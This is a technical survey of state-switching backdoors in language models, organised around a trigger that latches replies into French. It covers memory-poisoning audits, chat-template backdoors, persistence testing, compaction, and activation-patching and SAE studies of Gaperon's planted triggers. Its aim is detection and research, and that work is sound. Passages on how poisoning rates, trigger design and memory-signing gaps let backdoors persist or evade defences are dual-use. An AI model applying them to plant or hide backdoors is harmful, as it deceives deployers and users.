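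Without the stage tokens, the progression broke down. On EntailmentBank, the average match fell to 48.9, 11.1, 22.2 and 1.1 per cent for the four stages. The PrOntoQA figures of 98.1, 48.1, 51.4 and 50.5 per cent are harder to interpret. No answer can match two stages at once, so if removing the token had made the inputs for all four stages alike, these rates could not total more than 100 per cent, but they total 248. Either something else in the inputs still indicated the stage, or the scoring differed between stages. The EntailmentBank result is therefore clearer evidence that the models depended on the controller to supply the stage.

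Both counters keep their count, but the behaviour does not latch, so an input without a trigger gets a normal response even after Ding's threshold or in Imu's stage 4. A builder could change this with one line of code that adds the token to every later request, and the model would then only have to learn that the token means French. Such a system would pass any test of persistence, because the program would repeat the trigger each time. It would be no evidence that training can create a lasting internal state, and for the same reason it would be a poor test model for methods that look for one.

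### What a defender can read

A state kept in text or code is much easier to examine than one spread over internal activations. If the store in Dai's design saves a copy of its contents after each session, the deployer can find the session where the state first appeared and look for the trigger there, even if the odd behaviour came weeks later. The deployer can also change the stored state, rerun the session and see whether the behaviour changes. Researchers could do this with the grid-walking agent only after they had found the right LSTM cells.

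In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) use such copies to trace planted text through five memory systems. They identify the original entries by comparing the store before and after the session that introduced the text. When the text turns up in a later session, they can then tell whether it came from an original entry or from a copy the agent made afterwards. This matters for cleanup because deleting the original leaves the copies in place.

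*MemAudit* (2026) instead works back from a harmful action, replaying the events to estimate which stored memories caused it. According to the paper, someone must already have noticed the harm, and the auditor must be able to reconstruct what happened. The method also becomes less effective when many planted memories reinforce one another. A record of where each entry came from also helps. In tests reported in *memorywire* (2026), deleting entries from untrusted sources was the best of seven ways to recover a poisoned store.

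Code can be compared with a trusted copy. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) recommends this for a downloaded model's chat template, since a template is plain text and the original developer publishes an official version. Finding a difference is easy, but deciding whether it is harmful takes more work, because an added instruction may be valid code and still change how the model behaves. For the two counting designs, a deployer can more simply run the weights without the code that came with them. Imu's controller is a separate program, so the model never receives a stage token when someone runs the weights with their own software. Loading Ding's weights into a standard copy of BERT should also remove the counter.

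Defences that are applied only to the model can miss these switches. Ding and colleagues removed up to 10 per cent of the classifier's neurons, and the success rate after the threshold stayed at 99.2 per cent. This is unsurprising, because the module overrides the classifier's scores afterwards. They acknowledge that someone who inspects the model's structure by hand may find the module.

Someone who can read the state may not recognise it. In Salem's main experiments, routine text cleaning and paraphrasing by another model each removed the marks completely. A second version expressed the state through the content of the answer, and 95 of 100 such answers still carried it after paraphrasing. But that version was much harder to produce, and a prompted GPT-5.2 got it right only 18 per cent of the time.

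Checks on who wrote a memory entry can also miss the backdoor. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) examines two common protections for agent memory: flagging unusual entries and adding a cryptographic signature that shows which component wrote each entry. Both fail when the attacker controls a component that is allowed to write. In Dai's design, that component is the backdoored agent, which records its state with the same memory tool it uses for everything else, so the signature would be valid. Deleting the entry would leave the trained transitions in the weights, where the next trigger could activate them again.

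## Testing whether the switch holds

A tester can read the state directly if an agent stores it in a memory file. When the model itself holds the state, the tester has to infer it from the replies, and a French reply can have causes other than a latch. The procedure below assumes that the tester knows the trigger, as the builder of a test model does.

1. Write pairs of conversations that differ only in whether they contain the trigger.
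2. Log the tokens that reach the model and check that the trigger is among them.
3. Record the language of every later reply.
4. Plot the share of conversations still in French against the number of turns since the trigger.
5. Send the off-trigger, if there is one, and keep recording.
6. Edit the text or the model's internal state to find out which carrier holds the switch.

### Writing matched conversations

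The two conversations in a pair use the same user messages, written in advance, except that one contains the trigger and the other contains a placebo, such as a different Latin phrase with the same number of tokens. The token counts should match because some backdoors respond to the length of the input. The trigger should also come at different turns in different pairs, because activation can depend on the turn number alone, as in *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*.

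The order of the questions also needs to vary. If the hardest question always comes nine turns after the trigger, a failure caused by its difficulty can look like the switch fading. *DIAL* (2026), which tests whether a requested style lasts through a ten-turn conversation, controls for this by also presenting each request alone. Its method scored 0.75 at turn ten, while a variant trained with unrelated earlier turns before half the requests scored between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout the conversation.

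Tests with fixed user messages leave out users' reactions to the model's replies. Someone who suddenly gets replies in French may complain or start writing in French. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded user messages in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* to study how a model's earlier replies affect its later ones, and note that their results exclude such reactions. A second round of tests with simulated users, like those in the counselling study by Xia and colleagues, would include these reactions.

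Testers should run the same conversations on an untouched copy of the base model, because ordinary models change language too. *SEATauBench* (2026), a test of tool-using agents in Southeast Asian languages, found that turns in the wrong language became more common as conversations went on, reaching about 12 per cent in later turns, even though nobody had planted a trigger in the agents.

### Checking that the trigger arrived

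Before the model receives a conversation, chat software adds formatting, drops old messages when the text gets too long, and sometimes replaces them with a summary. If these changes remove the trigger, a tester can't learn anything about the backdoor from an English reply.

One experiment from 2026 measured how often that happens by putting a harmless marker string into chats and long documents and passing the text through a simulated pipeline. A program checked for the string in the raw messages, after the software had dropped old text, after formatting, and in the final tokens. Half of the 916,200 trials were controls without the string, and the program found it in none of them. The table shows how often the string reached the final tokens.

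| What the software keeps | Range across text sources | Selected positions |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 99–100% | not needed |
| Only the most recent messages | 45–65% in chats | start 33%, middle 55% |
| Only the last tokens | 35–45% | start or an old turn 21%, end 94% |
| Only the first tokens | 68–77% | system prompt 97% |
| The start and the end | 83–90% | not reported |

Whether the trigger stays in the context depends as much on its position as on the truncation policy. A test of persistence has to put the trigger in an early message, and software that keeps recent text drops early messages most often.

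The number of trials makes the experiment look broader than it is. The settings allow 16,800 combinations, so each ran about 55 times on average. The token limits were 512, 1,024 and 2,048, far below what current chat models accept, so the percentages won't apply to those models. The experiment used the tokenizers and chat formats of four small models but never had a model write a reply, so it can't show whether a backdoor would have activated or how long it would have lasted.

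It also checked only once per trial that the trigger had reached the model. A test of a latch has to check at every turn, because a trigger that arrives in message two can later drop out of the context. If the software keeps the last 2,048 tokens and each turn adds 150, the trigger disappears after about 14 turns. If the model stops using French at that point in every conversation, truncation is the likely cause, because lapses inside the model would normally be more scattered.

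### Measuring what happens next

A language-identification program can label the replies. It should label each sentence separately, because a reply can begin in French and continue in English, and it should mark replies that are mostly code or numbers as unclear.

The simplest curve is the share of triggered conversations whose reply k turns after the trigger is in French, plotted next to the same share for the controls. A second curve, S(k), counts only conversations that have been in French at every turn up to k. It depends on the lapse rate λ(k), the chance that a conversation still in French at turn k − 1 lapses at turn k:

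S(k) = (1 − λ(1)) × (1 − λ(2)) × … × (1 − λ(k))

If the first curve lies above the second, some conversations lapsed and then returned to French without a new trigger, so the information was still available somewhere. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) uses the same quantities to study when a chat model first abandons a correct answer under pressure.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Persistence | Number of turns until S(k) falls to one half, reported with the whole curve |
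| Lapse rate | First lapses at a given turn, divided by conversations still switched just before it |
| False activation rate | Activations without a trigger, divided by turns that began with the latch at 0 |
| Reset success | Conversations that return to English after the off-trigger and stay there for a set number of turns, divided by those in French just before it |

If 98 per cent of switched conversations stay switched at each turn, 67 per cent (0.98²⁰) are still switched after 20 turns, and half have lapsed after about 34. When S(k), the share still switched after k turns, is plotted on a logarithmic scale, a constant lapse rate gives a straight line. A bend shows that the lapse rate changes with the number of turns since the switch.

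Some conversations will end while still in French, so the tester knows only that the switch held at least until then. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) handles the same problem at its 20-step limit with Kaplan–Meier curves, a method from medical statistics. Suppose 100 conversations start in French. Ten lapse at turn 5, 40 end at turn 10 without a lapse, and ten of the remaining 50 lapse at turn 15. The estimated chance of staying in French past turn 15 is 0.90 × 0.80 = 72 per cent. Counting the 40 short conversations as if they had stayed in French would give 80 per cent, and excluding them would give 67 per cent.

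Testing whether the off-trigger worked takes several more turns, because the earlier French replies remain in the context. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) measured a related problem in ordinary models that had begun to accept a false claim after the user repeatedly pressed it. Telling the model to start afresh restored its normal accuracy in only 2 of 14 combinations of model and dataset, while deleting the earlier conversation restored it in all 14. A trained off-trigger may work much better than an untrained request, but one English reply isn't enough to show that it does.

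### Small error rates in long sessions

Because a latch keeps its mistakes, even rare ones add up. If it activates falsely on 0.1 per cent of turns and never lapses, the share of conversations switched by turn n is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

After 200 turns, false activations have switched 18 per cent of conversations to French. Averaged over all 200 turns, about 9 per cent of replies are in French, roughly 90 times as many as with an ordinary backdoor that has the same false activation rate.

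Rates of this size are realistic. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested backdoors on 5,000 ordinary queries per configuration. One-word triggers activated falsely on 0.8 to 1.2 per cent of queries, two-word triggers on 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, and five-word triggers on 0.1 per cent. The next table shows how such rates would affect a latch, although the backdoors tested were not latches.

| False activations per turn | Switched after 20 turns | Switched after 200 turns |
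|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 18% |
| 0.3% | 6% | 45% |
| 1.0% | 18% | 87% |
| 1.2% | 21% | 91% |

Training a backdoor to persist may raise its false trigger rate. With 500 poisoned dialogues, the models that Xia and colleagues trained to keep steering for 15 replies had false trigger rates of 1.39 to 2.26 per cent on clean dialogues. Models trained to misbehave in one reply stayed at or below 0.16 per cent with the same number of poisoned dialogues. The longer dialogues also contained 15 times as many poisoned replies, so the difference may come from the extra poisoned replies rather than from persistence.

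Lapses limit how many conversations false activations leave switched. With a false activation rate a and a lapse rate b, the share of switched conversations settles at a/(a + b), whether or not they began with a trigger. If a is 0.1 per cent and b is 2 per cent, that share is about 5 per cent. The triggered curve therefore falls towards the control curve, not towards zero, and persistence is visible only in the gap between them.

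Even if a test produces no false activations in 300 independent trials, the true rate could still be about 1 per cent. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false activations is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5 per cent when p is 1 per cent. At that rate per turn, the latch would be on by the end of 87 per cent of 200-turn sessions. Lowering the upper limit on p to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials without an error.

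Those trials have to be independent, so 30 turns from each of ten conversations don't count as 300 trials. Li and colleagues calculate their uncertainty by resampling whole conversations, which keeps related turns together. The same method suits persistence curves.

### When a summary replaces the history

Long sessions often outgrow the context window. Agent software then usually has the model summarise the work so far, discards the old text and continues from the summary, which is called compaction. No published study appears to have tested how compaction affects a state-switching backdoor, but several have measured how well ordinary instructions survive it.

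*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tracks three rules that a programming task states once, at the start. The prompt for each summary asked the model to keep constraints, but on average the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 leaving out 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. Some of the rise from the first summary to the thirtieth may reflect which models needed many summaries, but a rule that one summary omits cannot return in the next.

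They also examined 269 constraints from 44 real coding sessions. The next summary dropped 6.2 per cent of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9 per cent of the instructions about how to work. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tested standing instructions such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm", and Salle and colleagues report that only about 17 per cent survived. A Latin phrase unrelated to the task would probably survive no more often.

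The trigger phrase can also survive in a form that no longer activates the backdoor. The trigger-delivery experiment tried three kinds of artificial summary. Copying old turns preserved the exact string, paraphrasing preserved only the meaning of triggers that had one, and a summary without content preserved nothing. A paraphrase is a near-miss of the trigger, so the tester has to run the model to find out whether it still activates the backdoor.

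The model can keep answering in French after the trigger phrase is no longer in the context. A switched model may write its summary of the conversation in French, or write in English that the assistant has been answering in French. Either summary then opens the new context and can keep the behaviour going. To check whether the summary is sustaining the behaviour, the tester can replace it with an English one that gives the same facts but doesn't mention language.

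A test of what the words alone can carry must also clear the model's old internal state. *MEMENTO* (2026) describes models that summarise blocks of their own text and then hide the originals, while keeping the cached vectors of each summary. The model computed those vectors when it could still attend to the original block, so they contain information that the summary's words don't. To remove that information, the test must discard the cache and process the summaries afresh.

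A lapse after compaction may be due to the length of the session rather than the compaction itself. *Governance Decay* (2026) separates constraints that a summary deletes from constraints that remain in a long context but receive too little attention. Running the same conversation with a context window large enough to avoid compaction distinguishes the two causes.

### Finding the carrier by changing one thing

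A persistence curve shows how long the model keeps replying in French, but not why. To find out why, the tester takes a conversation that is still in French, changes one possible cause, and generates the next reply.

#### Delete the trigger and recompute

The tester replaces the trigger phrase in message two with the placebo, leaves the French replies in place, and has the model process the whole text again. If the next reply is still French, the earlier replies are enough to keep the model replying in French. If it is English, the model needed the trigger, but the test doesn't show whether it referred back to the phrase in the text or stored a bit in a recurrent state, because reprocessing the edited text removes the phrase's influence in either case.

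The untouched model should be given the same edited text, because it may continue in French too. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) kept the question the same, varied what came before it, and found that a Llama 3.1 model tended to repeat earlier refusals and flattery, but had a much weaker tendency to repeat hallucinations. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) also found that quirks of style spread from one reply to the next.

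#### Keep the trigger and replace the replies

Next, the tester restores the trigger and replaces the French replies. The tester can use the method of Li and colleagues, who replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. Because this also shortened the text, they repeated the word to match the original length in 264 conversations. The average gain in score hardly changed (0.068 instead of 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1).

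They then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7 per cent of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the final score, although most replacements changed nothing. For one model, they also reran conversations without any edits to see how much the answers varied anyway. Anyone testing whether a switch holds needs the same check, because a single English reply after an edit could be due to chance.

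When testing a language switch, replacing the French replies with "Acknowledged" would push the model towards English, because the word is English. A row of digits removes the French without this effect. The tester can also vary the proportion of French replies in the history. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) similarly varied the share of wrong answers in the history while keeping the later turn the same, and found that more past errors led to more new ones. For a language switch, the tester could use 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent French replies, each with and without the trigger. If the trigger sustains the switch, the model would answer in French much more often with the trigger than without it, whatever the proportion of French in the history. If the earlier replies sustain it, the rate of French answers would rise with that proportion and be similar with and without the trigger.

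If the model stops answering in French when its earlier replies are replaced, a particular word in those replies may have kept it going, rather than the language. Zhang and colleagues trained models to respond to a particular word in their own earlier answer, and "innate" and "recessive" worked as well as the original word. Substituting French replies written by the untouched model can test this, because it keeps the language but removes any such word.

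#### Block the trigger's cache entries

In a transformer, the tester can leave the text unchanged and stop later tokens from attending to the trigger's entries in the key-value cache. If the model continues in French, its output may still depend on the trigger, because tokens processed before the block have already attended to it and their own cached vectors may contain information about it.

Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, showed how large this effect can be. The model read a rule that it may cancel an order only if the order's status is "pending", followed by the status and more text. Li then changed the status in the cache and left everything after it as it was. The model still decided by the old status. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the decision that the new status calls for, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.028. Recomputing everything after the status gave 1.0. The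 model had evidently computed the decision while reading and stored it in later tokens, often punctuation and line breaks. Copying the eight most influential of these positions gave 0.74 to 0.79, compared with at most 0.035 for eight random ones.

When the model reasoned step by step before answering, changing the status alone was enough, because it referred back to the status in its reasoning. Testers should therefore run this intervention both with and without reasoning.

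In *KVEraser*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about deleted passages. Removing a passage's entries and moving the rest of the cache up to fill the gap could fail completely, so they treat full recomputation as the exact reference. For the language switch, comparing blocking with recomputation helps show where the information was held. If blocking the entries ends the French, the model was looking the phrase up directly. If only recomputation ends it, the information was in later cached vectors (or in a recurrent state, if the model has one).

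#### Move the recurrent state

A recurrent state can be copied from a conversation that contains the trigger into one that has the same messages but a placebo in place of the trigger. If the model then starts to reply in French in the second conversation, the state is enough to carry the switch. The state should be copied just after the trigger, before the model has written any French, because a later state would also contain traces of the French replies.

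This test is most informative for hybrid models, which have both recurrent and attention layers. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) kept either the recurrent state or the key-value cache from a context and dropped the other, in Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B. Without the recurrent state, the models lost the response language, persona and tone that the context had set. They kept all of these without the key-value cache, but could no longer report the value for a specific key. The models had no backdoors, but the result suggests that a backdoor's language switch in such a hybrid would depend mainly on the recurrent state, even though the model could still retrieve the trigger through attention.

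The copy has to be complete. According to *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026), each recurrent layer in the Qwen3.5 models keeps a matrix that summarizes the text and a short history of recent inputs. The history affects what the layer reads from the matrix and what it writes next. Copying only the matrix would pair it with another conversation's recent inputs.

The recipient may also change only because a foreign state has disturbed it. *LatentPort* (2026), which transfers memory between two models of different sizes, compared the correct state with one from the wrong text. The correct state made the right next token about 2.6 times as probable on average. The equivalent control for a latch is a state from another conversation that contains the placebo. A triggered donor on a different topic is also useful, because the switch should be the main thing it shares with the first donor.

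#### Reading the outcomes together

| Change | If the next reply is French | If it is English |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the trigger with the placebo and recompute | Earlier French replies can sustain the switch | The model needs the trigger, by lookup or through stored state |
| Keep the trigger, replace the French replies and recompute | The trigger is enough | The replies carry the switch, through their language or a word in them |
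| Block only the trigger's cache entries | Later cached vectors, a recurrent state or the replies hold the information | The model looks the trigger up directly |
| Copy a triggered recurrent state into an untriggered conversation | The recurrent state is enough | That state alone is not enough |
| Copy an untriggered recurrent state into a triggered conversation | Attention or the replies can sustain the switch | The model needs the recurrent state |

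If the trigger and the model's earlier replies are each enough to keep it answering in French, the French will continue when the tester removes only the trigger or replaces only the replies. So continued French in both tests doesn't rule out either as a cause. Removing both together should end the French. If it doesn't, the tester should look for a false activation, a trigger based on turn number or length, or a program around the model that stores the state.

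## Locating the switch inside a test model

Deleting text or blocking cache entries can show which carrier holds a switch. To find the layers and vectors involved, researchers have to examine the internals of a model whose trigger they already know.

### The Gaperon models

Most of this work uses Gaperon, a family of English-French language models with about 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (*Gaperon*, 2025) planted two harmless triggers in the models during pretraining, each a sequence of three Latin words. One makes the model continue an English text in French, and the other makes it continue in German. For each trigger, the training data included 25,600 English passages that switch to the other language after the trigger. The model saw each passage once among 2 to 4 trillion tokens. On 1,000 new documents, the French trigger worked 91.2 per cent of the time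 in the smallest model, 98.9 in the middle one and 99.3 in the largest. The German rates were about one percentage point lower on average.

A much smaller number of examples may not be enough. Apertus, another openly released model family, has a German trigger planted with only 50 conversations, repeated twice in training. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues could not get Apertus to switch reliably in early tests (*LLM Forensics*, 2026).

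In the studies below, Gaperon continues a text instead of answering messages, so "staying on" means that the switch lasts through the words that follow the trigger. There is no off-trigger. In the published training examples, all the text after the trigger is in the new language, so the trigger and the French after it always appeared together in training.

### Attention heads that the trigger shares with ordinary French

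Activation patching means copying an internal value from one run of a model into another and measuring how the output changes. Suppose the first run's prompt contains the trigger and the second's contains a harmless phrase instead. If copying a single attention head's output from the first run into the second makes the model more likely to continue in French, that head carries information about the trigger.

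In February 2026, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues used this method in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* to find two sets of heads in each Gaperon model. To find the trigger heads, they compared English passages ending in the real trigger with the same passages ending in a fake one. They wrote ten fake Latin triggers per language, each with the same number of tokens per word as the real trigger. They then replaced a head's output in the fake-trigger run with its average output in the real-trigger runs, using the average to remove whatever was specific to one passage. They measured how much this raised the probability of the first token of the French continuation.

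The runs for the language heads used no trigger. One began with a French passage and the other with its English original, and both continued with the same French text.

The researchers took the ten strongest heads from each set and compared them with the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If X heads are shared, the index is

X / (20 − X)

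so 0.18 means three shared heads, 0.33 means five and 0.43 means six. Across the models and languages, the overlap between trigger heads and language heads ranged from 0.18 to 0.43. In the 8-billion model it was 0.33 for French and 0.43 for German. That model has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average.

The same language heads also responded to Italian and Spanish, which had no planted trigger, so the backdoor did not create them. The most strongly shared head in each model produced similar outputs after the trigger and after ordinary text in the target language, with cosine similarities between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the smallest model (0.13).

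Removing the shared heads had a less uniform effect. The models became clearly worse at predicting German, with or without the trigger, but the two larger ones predicted French about as well as when the same number of random heads was removed. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that Gaperon was trained on so much French that it has other ways to produce it. The shared heads therefore carry information about French, but the larger models don't depend on them to produce it.

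### The route from the trigger to the first French word

In May 2026, Kulumba and colleagues followed the French trigger through the 8-billion model. Their measure was the average score for a set of common French tokens minus the average for a set of English ones, taken at the position where the model predicts the first word after the trigger. They compared a run with the trigger to a corrupted run, in which random noise replaced the trigger's input vectors. Then they copied one component at a time from the first run into the second and calculated

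recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (triggered − corrupted)

In a typical case, the triggered score was +5.5 and the corrupted score was −0.9, so a patch that raised the score to +3.1 would count as recovering about 62 per cent of the difference.

The layers are numbered from 0 to 31, and the route has three phases.

In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information from the nine trigger tokens into the vector at the last one. No single head accounts for more than about 3 per cent of the effect, and the top ten together account for 20 to 25 per cent.

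In layers 8 to 30, the signal stays in that position's vector, but a probe for French doesn't detect it. Kulumba and colleagues trained a probe for each layer on 30 pairs of French and English sentences. The probes correctly identified ordinary French text in every layer, but after the trigger they classified the vector as English in most of the later middle layers, most clearly in layers 17 to 26.

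The last feed-forward network, in layer 31, turns the signal into high scores for French words. Copying its output alone gave a recovery of 62 per cent.

Because of the first phase, the tokens within each Latin word must be in the right order, but the order of the words matters much less. Five of the six possible word orders worked in at least 96 per cent of tests, and the sixth, the complete reversal, worked in 69.8 per cent. A builder who wants only the exact phrase to set a latch would therefore have to include reordered phrases among the near-misses in training.

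#### The bottleneck

Kulumba and colleagues then reversed the experiment, putting a corrupted vector into the triggered run at the last trigger token. This removed nearly all of the preference for French, whichever layer they chose. This is bound to happen in the final layer, because the model predicts the next word from that vector alone. The result for earlier layers is more informative, because the other trigger tokens were still intact and later layers could have used them again, but this did not restore the preference.

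Erasing the trigger's key-value cache entries in only the late layers had no effect. Extending the erasure back towards layer 17 gradually weakened the signal. By the late layers, the model has already moved the information it uses from the earlier trigger tokens to the last one.

Corrupting runs with noise produced repeated characters, code fragments or other nonsense instead of English in 6 of 10 outputs that the researchers checked. They therefore repeated the main measurements with common English words in place of the trigger. The recovery figures from the two methods agreed within about three points in layers 7, 15 and 31. In layer 3, however, recovery was 1 per cent with noise and 47 per cent with English words, so the layer where the signal starts to form is uncertain.

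### Whether the two studies conflict

Lasnier and colleagues conclude that triggers reuse the components the model normally uses for language, whereas Kulumba and colleagues describe a signal that travels separately from them. These findings mostly concern different stages of the network. Three of the shared heads for French are in layers 27 and 30, close to the output, while the probes fail mainly in layers 17 to 26. The route that Kulumba and colleagues found also ends in ordinary language components, because the last feed-forward network handles the trigger signal and natural French in the same way. A trigger signal can therefore have its own form in the middle layers and still produce French through the usual components.

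The studies also agree that the representation of the trigger forms in the early layers. Lasnier and colleagues found that it forms within the first 7.5 to 12.5 per cent of the 8-billion-parameter model's depth, or roughly layers 2 to 4, while Kulumba and colleagues found that it forms in layers 3 to 7.

The claim of a separate subspace needs some caution, though, because the signal can be at right angles to a "French direction" only if such a direction exists. Kulumba and colleagues calculated one from each sentence pair and found that the pairs agreed well only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29 there was no stable direction to compare the signal with. The safer conclusion is that a probe trained on ordinary French fails to recognise the triggered state in those layers.

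The studies don't settle how much the attention layers in the second half of the network contribute. Kulumba and colleagues write that no component between layers 8 and 30 adds to the signal, but in their own measurements, attention in layer 17 accounts for 22 per cent of the effect, with a standard deviation of 15 points across prompts. Lasnier and colleagues also found a head in layer 17 that responds to both the French and the German trigger, but their effect sizes can't settle the question because they used fake triggers instead of noise and measured a single token's probability. The same five people wrote both papers, so their agreement is not an independent replication.

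### Features that detect, carry and act

A probe can find only the property it was trained to find. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, instead breaks a model's activations into many separate patterns without being told what to look for. It is a small network that approximates an activation vector x as

x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + hₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature. Each h is zero or positive and gives that feature's strength on the current token. Training rewards an accurate approximation and penalises using many features, so nearly all h values are zero for any one token. The SAEs for the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model had 32,768 or 131,072 features for vectors of 4,096 numbers.

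In September 2026, Antoun and colleagues used SAEs to separate features that merely respond to the trigger from features that control the switch. First they looked for features that were active on the last token of the trigger but not in two kinds of control text: ordinary requests to translate into French or German, and a sample of the pretraining data. The translation requests help to rule out features that respond to any mention of the target language. The score for each feature was

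F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of the feature's activations that come from the trigger, and recall is the share of triggers that activate it. An F1 of 1 means that the feature is active on every trigger and on nothing else.

Next, they tested how the features affect continuations of up to 64 tokens. They set groups of features to zero in triggered prompts (ablation) and added a feature's direction to prompts without a trigger (steering). A language-identification program then labelled the language of each continuation.

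The table gives results for layer 15. Each SAE reads the output of attention, the output of the feed-forward network, or the residual stream, the running vector to which both add their results. Each figure is the best from four SAEs, so figures in the same row can come from different SAEs.

| Trigger | Features from | F1 | Target language after steering | Drop in target language after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
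| French | attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | feed-forward | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | attention | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | feed-forward | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

All three places contain features that detect the trigger almost perfectly, but only those in the residual stream have much effect on the output. In the best French example, ablating the selected features reduced the share of French continuations from 82 to 3 per cent. Steering with one of these features produced French continuations for 89 per cent of prompts without the trigger.

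Antoun and colleagues distinguish three roles:

- Detecting features are active when the trigger is present. Changing them may do nothing.
- Carrying features pass the condition on to later layers. Ablating them stops the switch, and adding them can sometimes start it.
- Output features reflect the language the model has already chosen.

The third group appeared in the last layer. The best French feature in that layer was active on 95 per cent of triggers, but only 19 per cent of its activations came from triggers. Ablating the selected features left the share of French continuations at 77 per cent, compared with 71 per cent before. Steering never produced French in more than 3 per cent of continuations.

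Identifying a feature that acts on the behaviour requires intervening on it, not just observing when it is active. A feature can be both a carrier and a detector. The best carrying feature in layer 15 was also an excellent detector, with an F1 of 0.999.

#### How firm the separation is

The French steering result depends heavily on which SAE is used, and it was less repeatable than stopping the switch by ablation. Of the four SAEs that read the residual stream in layer 15, two distorted the activations so much that the trigger stopped working even without ablation. With a third, ablation caused a drop of 61 points, but steering produced only 4 per cent French.

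Steering with these trigger features failed completely for German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the model was trained on too little German for one feature to be enough. This can't be the whole explanation, because a feature from an SAE they trained on text without triggers made the same model write German for 93 per cent of prompts. The features linked to the German trigger may be necessary for the switch but not sufficient.

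The SAEs also help to explain why the probes failed at some layers. In a separate set of SAEs, one for each layer, steering with a trigger feature in layer 22 produced French for 54 per cent of prompts. Layer 22 is in the range where Kulumba and colleagues' probes classified the triggered vector as English. The condition was therefore readable there, but not with a classifier for ordinary French.

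Using a minimum F1 of 0.8, Antoun and colleagues found features shared by the French and German triggers in 13 of 27 eligible layers of the 8-billion-parameter model and in none of 10 layers of the smallest model. Lasnier and colleagues saw a similar trend in attention heads, where the overlap between French and German trigger heads rose from 0.18 in the smallest model to 0.43 in the largest. Larger models may use a common mechanism to detect a trigger and then select the language separately.

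### What happens after the first French word

The patching experiments in the first two studies measured only the first token after the trigger. Lasnier and colleagues scored the whole continuation when they removed heads, but they used a single average over text that was already in the target language. The SAE study covered up to 64 tokens, but it kept the intervention active throughout generation and gave the whole continuation one label. None of these experiments shows whether the model still needs the trigger at the twentieth word. The grid-walking agent is better studied in this respect, because Yang and colleagues edited its step-response units while it was walking and saw it change direction.

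The bottleneck result doesn't extend to later words either. The last position is the end of the trigger when the model predicts the first French word, but by the second prediction it is the French word the model has just written. The model can bring information about the trigger to this new position by attending to earlier ones, or it can continue in French without that information, because the French word already makes more French likely.

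The oldest study of these mechanisms shows the difficulty in a simple form. Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, trained toy transformers with three layers and 338,000 parameters on lists of words without grammar. Positive words followed positive words and negative words followed negative ones, except that a trigger word turned a positive list negative. They replaced one component at a time with its average output on text without the trigger. Doing this to any of the three feed-forward networks eliminated the negative predictions after the trigger. They could also bring the backdoor back with a much simpler substitute for a feed-forward network:

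f(h) = σ × (a · h) × a

Here h is the incoming vector, a is the main direction in which the original network's output varied, and σ is an adjustable number that controls the backdoor's strength. In a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 model, averaging out the feed-forward network in one layer (the second, third or fourth) lowered the backdoor's success rate from 29 per cent to between 13 and 19 per cent.

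The main components in the toy models were in early layers, while the largest single effect in Gaperon came from the last feed-forward network. The models, training and methods differ too much to treat this as a contradiction. Activation patching, the main tool in the Gaperon studies, was inconclusive in the toy models.

In the toy model, a long run of negative words may not mean that the model remembers the trigger. The model had already learned that one negative word follows another, so the trigger only had to produce the first negative word. The rest of the list would stay negative even if the model kept no information about the trigger.

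#### How far one word can carry a language

Models without a backdoor show a similar effect. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) studied Llama 3 8B, which often slips into English when a user writes in another language. They found the first token in the wrong language, replaced it with the token a multilingual version of the model would have written, and let the original model continue. The share of replies entirely in the right language rose from 36.5 to 68.9 per cent on average across 15 languages, and from 59.3 to 84.0 per cent for French.

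A single token can therefore decide the language of much of the text that follows. But the users' questions also favoured the right language because they were written in it, and about three in ten replies still went wrong. The result makes self-continuation a likely cause of lasting French in Gaperon, though the trigger may also contribute.

A backdoor can also carry over from step to step without written words. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) describes one in models that reason through a series of internal vectors instead of text. A probe could perfectly separate triggered from clean runs using the first of these vectors, before the model had written anything.

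### The patching experiment that would separate the two causes

In a transformer, a held state can be recomputed entirely from the text. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) reports that six models each generated the same 30 tokens whether they used their key-value cache or recomputed everything from the text at each step. A held state therefore has to mean that the vectors at earlier positions contain information about the trigger and that the model still uses it. To test for this, an experimenter has to keep the later words the same and vary only the trigger.

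1. Take an English passage and add either the real trigger or a fake one with the same number of tokens.
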